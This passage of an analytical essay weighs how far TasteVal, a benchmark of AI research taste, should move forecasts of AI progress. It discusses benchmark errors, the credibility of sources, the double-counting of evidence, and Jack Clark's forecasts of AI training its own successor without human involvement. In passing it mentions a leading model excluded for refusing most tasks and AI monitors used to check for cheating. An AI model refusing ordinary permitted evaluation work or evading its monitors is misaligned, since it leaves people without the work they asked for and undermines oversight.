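| Spread of the earlier belief | No transfer uncertainty | Transfer spread 0.35 | Transfer spread 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (firmly held) | 6.2 | 7.0 | 7.6 |
| 0.5 | 5.2 | 5.9 | 6.7 |
| 1.0 (little more than a guess) | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5.6 |

Two careful people can therefore read the same paper and end up with forecasts of 4.8 and 7.6. Debating the spreads would help them more than debating the result.

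In the middle row, halving the transfer spread from 0.7 to 0.35 lowers the median from 6.7 to 5.9. Measuring the rate on TasteVal's kind of task without error would lower it only to 6.6. Evidence that gains on TasteVal carry over to real research would be much more useful to this forecaster than more tasks of the same kind.

With a transfer spread of 0.7, the update narrows the forecaster's 95% interval from 3.0–21 points per doubling to 3.0–15. TasteVal has made very slow growth less plausible without making very fast growth more plausible.

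The calculation assumes that taste is as likely to double faster in real research than on the test as it is to double slower. Someone who expects each doubling to take 1.5 times as many points in real research should treat the measurement as 6.9 points per doubling instead of 4.6. The median then falls only from 8 to 7.6. This correction matters more than most of the choices in the table, and it is almost entirely a matter of judgement.

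Some doubts also can't be represented by a spread. A forecaster might think that TasteVal either measures something that matters in real research or has nothing to do with it. If she thinks these are equally likely, her new forecast is an equal mix of the face-value forecast and her old one, with a median of about 6.0. If she gives the test a one-in-four chance of being relevant, the median is about 6.8, close to the result for a transfer spread of 0.7.

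In the AI Futures Model, the full change from 8 to 4.6 brought the median arrival of superintelligence forward by about a year and a half. If the date moved in proportion to the weight, a weight of 0.31 would bring it forward by about six months. This is a rough interpolation, and rerunning the simulations would be better.

### P-Zero Research as a source

The spreads should also reflect who produced the number. P-Zero Research is small and new, but its two lead researchers, Jaffe and Sherburn, both worked on MLE-bench, a well-known test of how well AI agents do machine-learning engineering. On his personal page, Sherburn lists SWE-bench Verified and PaperBench among the results of his contract work for the OpenAI team that assesses dangerous capabilities.

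Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organization formerly named Open Philanthropy, funded TasteVal. Under its old name, it had called for harder benchmarks that could "rule in" risks, so that a high enough score would be evidence of a real danger. A funder with that aim is more likely to pay for a test of automated research than for a test of something harmless, which helps explain the choice of subject but gives little reason to doubt the measurements.

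P-Zero Research has no model to sell, which matters because a developer can choose benchmarks that make its own model look good. AI Evaluation (2026), a monthly digest, describes a case from May in which CAISI, the evaluation arm of the US standards agency NIST, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model was competitive on the benchmarks DeepSeek had reported, but did worse on a held-out set that CAISI had committed to in advance. CAISI estimated that it was about eight months behind the leading American models.

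Jaffe and Sherburn also published two results that weaken their headline claim. Their abstract gives the 14.6-month doubling time for final scores, and the paper includes an experiment where hiding the metric roughly halved the multiplier. Publishing both is some evidence that they weren't only trying to alarm people.

Jaffe and Sherburn's independence has limits. An outside group can test only models that the companies sell and that will do the tasks. They left out Fable 5.0 because it refused most of the tasks, so the trend lacks one of the leading models of 2026. They also relied on Anthropic's models for the coding agent, the monitors and the cheating check. If Anthropic's models interpreted one another's instructions more accurately, their scores would be too high. The rejection rates show no clear sign of this, since the monitor rejected 0.6 descriptions per attempt from GPT-6 Astra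 and 0.5 from Opus 5.5.

The group is closer to the people who make the forecasts. The AI Futures Project helped with the design, and Tom Cunningham, whose economic model Jaffe and Sherburn extended, commented on a draft. Vincent Cheng led the experiment on predicting scores and also co-wrote METR's work on the expenditure horizon. These people have relevant expertise, and their advice probably improved the test, but a mistaken assumption common in this circle could have passed every stage of review.

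Outsiders can't inspect the tasks, which is the more serious gap. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote all eight, spending an estimated 30 hours on each, and also made the naive solutions that mark the bottom of the performance scale. They had people and AI agents try to break each task, and they revised or dropped any that failed. But the only task they published is one they did not use, so readers have to trust their description of the ones they did.

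They also designed the main measure, and some of its details would benefit from independent review. To put weak and strong models on one scale, they compare some models with another model instead of the experts and convert the result, and the conversion factor varies by up to ninefold between tasks. Their uncertainty intervals account for some of the conversion error but treat the choice of models for these comparisons as fixed. If the true measurement spread were 0.4 instead of 0.27, the face-value median in the worked update would rise from 5.2 to 5.7. With a transfer spread of 0.7, the same change would raise it from 6.7 to 6.9.

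The October paper includes no run by an outside group. Secrecy makes an outside check harder but not impossible. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unpublished safety prompts without either side having to reveal its secrets. Both parties approved the code, and then the encrypted prompts and the model's weights went into a sealed part of Google's hardware. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the results. A similar arrangement might let outsiders run TasteVal, although an attempt that trains models for 40 hours is much harder to seal off than a list of prompts.

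Another group could also write eight new tasks. Repeating the comparison with people would be expensive, since 24 expert attempts at $9,123 each come to about $219,000. But the growth rate, the part that forecasting models use, can be measured without experts. If GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5 each attempted every task six times, the results would show how much more efficient the newer model is. At Opus 5.5's average cost, those 96 attempts would come to about $27,000, not counting the time to write the tasks.

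### How earlier evaluations have held up

Several of the best-known AI evaluations needed correction in 2026. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In March, METR corrected a modelling problem, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20% (*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026).

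That correction hardly affects the trend. In January, METR had estimated that horizons were doubling every 89 days. At that rate, a 20% cut in a model's horizon equals about a month of progress. If the newest model's horizon fell by 20% and that of a model from two years earlier stayed the same, the doubling time between them would rise from 89 to about 93 days.

A short trend like TasteVal's is more sensitive to an error in one score. Cutting only the Opus 5.5 score by 20% would lengthen the doubling time between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5 from 3.1 to 3.4 months. That is still well inside the published interval, so an error of the size METR found would not overturn the result.

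Mistakes in the problems themselves can be more serious. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) accompanied an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark. When an answer key is wrong, a model can lose credit for a correct solution, so such errors may hide progress as well as exaggerate it.

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark for fixing faults in real software, had flaws that pushed scores in opposite directions. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) covers an audit OpenAI published in February, which examined 138 of the 500 problems, all ones that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those 138 had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved everything correctly could still have scored only about 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of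 the problems in training, which would raise their scores.

Jaffe and Sherburn designed TasteVal to avoid both faults. Its tasks are unpublished and have a continuous score instead of a pass mark. But there are only eight tasks, so each has a lot of influence. Suppose the multiplier doubles every 3.5 months on seven tasks, but a scoring error makes it appear to double every 1.5 months on the eighth. Averaging the growth rates across all eight would give a doubling time of 3.0 months. One bad task could therefore distort the figure noticeably, but it would take several to create the whole acceleration.

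Even a sound measurement is easy to misread. ChinaTalk's *AI Evals for the Situation Room, Explained* points out that a time horizon of 20 hours means Claude could do a task that would probably take a person that long, not that Claude worked for 20 hours. METR's test also has few very long tasks, so the error bars become very wide once models can solve them. METR warned in May that its values above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Someone who looks only at the chart's steep line will draw very different conclusions from someone who looks only at its error bars.

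Readers can easily make similar mistakes with TasteVal. Exame cautioned its readers that a multiplier of 2.3 for Opus 5.5 doesn't mean the model is 2.3 times as good as a researcher at every kind of research, and that general intelligence isn't doubling every three months.

This history justifies widening the measurement's spread, but not keeping the old forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) found that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. If experts also underestimate progress in research taste, a forecaster should lower the prior median of 8 or hold it less firmly. Widening the prior's spread from 0.5 to 1.0 changes the result of the worked update from 6.7 to 5.6.

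However, the finding is about benchmarks. If experts routinely underestimate benchmark scores but judge real research about right, fast growth on a new benchmark was likely anyway and is weak evidence about the research. The forecaster in the earlier example who gave fast growth a 45% chance under the slow view was reasoning this way. The institute's finding therefore supports a faster forecast more strongly for the next TasteVal score than for research at AI companies.

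### How forecasts changed after TasteVal

The most prominent public change in a forecast came from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In May 2026, he put the chance of an AI system that could train a more powerful successor with no human involvement at 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. In October, he wrote that full recursive self-improvement was now more likely to become possible in 2027, though he had previously thought 2028 more likely. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* reports that he based the change partly on TasteVal and partly on recent mathematical results by AI that looked creative.

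Exame describes the change as bringing his estimate forward by a year, but his probabilities may have moved much less than that suggests. His wording fits either a slight shift or a larger one. If "by 2027" meant by the end of that year, his May figures gave about 30% to the whole period through 2027 and about 30% to 2028 alone, so a slight shift would be enough to make 2027 the likelier year. But if he now thinks there is a better-than-even chance by the end of 2027, his odds have gone from 3:7 to at least 1:1, which implies a likelihood ratio of at least 2.3 for everything he learned between May and October.

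Clark was also leaning towards 2027 before TasteVal came out. In August, he guessed in *Import AI 469* (Clark, 2026) that AI would match people on DiG-bench, a test of making discoveries in games, by the middle of 2027. He expected recursive self-improvement to "seriously kick off" at that point.

TasteVal also provides little evidence about creativity, since none of the submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn labelled counted as invented. According to NDTV, Clark had argued that creativity was the key variable, and said at the beginning of 2026 that AI had not yet shown it in a major way.

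Mathematical results are more relevant to creativity. Clark reports in *Import AI 480* that a system from the company Physical Superintelligence, running an unreleased Anthropic model, later proved a conjecture about quantum computers that had been open since 2008. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted the result. This is good evidence that AI can produce something new. But mathematics with a proof checker gives even cleaner feedback than TasteVal does, so the proof doesn't reduce the doubt about slow and ambiguous research.

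Clark may also know things that outsiders don't, because he can see unreleased models and how Anthropic's researchers use them. That is a reason to give his opinion some weight apart from the TasteVal result, but it also makes his statement a poor guide to how much TasteVal alone should change someone else's forecast. In addition, his company benefits if people believe its models are about to become much more capable.

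The title of the AI Futures Project's November update also points to 2027. The update came about a month after TasteVal, but the group's forecasts depend on much besides taste, so the timing doesn't show that TasteVal caused the change. Anyone who uses the group's model should first check its current setting for taste. If that has already moved from 8 towards 4.6, applying TasteVal again would count the same result twice.

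### Counting the same evidence twice

Clark's statement partly repeats TasteVal, and news reports about the statement repeat Clark. A forecaster who reads TasteVal, the statement and two of the reports could easily feel that four sources agree, but only Clark's other evidence and his private knowledge add to TasteVal.

Different numbers from one study can cause the same problem. The doubling times of 3.0 months and 4.6 ECI points come from the same runs on the same tasks, so they describe one result, but they differ in what they assume about general progress. Gaining 4.6 points every three months would mean about 18 points a year. The longer trend is about 14 points a year, which implies a doubling about every four months. A forecaster who uses the three-month figure and also adds an allowance for faster general progress counts part of the recent acceleration twice.

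Tests by different groups can also overlap, because they often use the same models. METR's finding that Anthropic sped up and TasteVal's finding that taste sped up both depend heavily on the models Anthropic built in 2026. If one improvement in training made all of those models better, both measurements would rise. They would both be good evidence of that improvement, but not independent evidence that taste in particular will keep growing quickly.

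A second evaluation should move a forecast less if its tasks resemble those in the first. Suppose a second group writes new tasks, also with clean scores and quick results, and again finds 4.6 points per doubling with a spread of 0.27. If the two tests had entirely separate errors, including transfer errors of 0.7 each, the median in the worked update would fall from 6.7 to 6.2. But if clean, quick tasks overstate growth in real research, both tests overstate it by the same amount. With a fully shared transfer error, the second test lowers the median by only about 0.05.

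For n tests with equal errors and a correlation of ρ between them, the number of independent tests they are worth is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In this example, the shared transfer error contributes a variance of 0.49 to a total of 0.563, so the correlation between any two tests' errors, ρ, is about 0.87. Two such tests give as much information as 1.07 independent ones, and ten give as much as 1.13.

A less precise study can add more information than another precise one if its errors have different sources. Suppose someone repeated the shadow evaluations, in which agents work on the questions of unpublished papers, with each new generation of models. The resulting growth rate might have a spread as large as 1.0, because reviewers are inconsistent and there are few projects. But the work would be much closer to real research, so the transfer spread might be only 0.35. If its errors were independent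 of TasteVal's, this study would add about seven times as much information as a second precise test like TasteVal.
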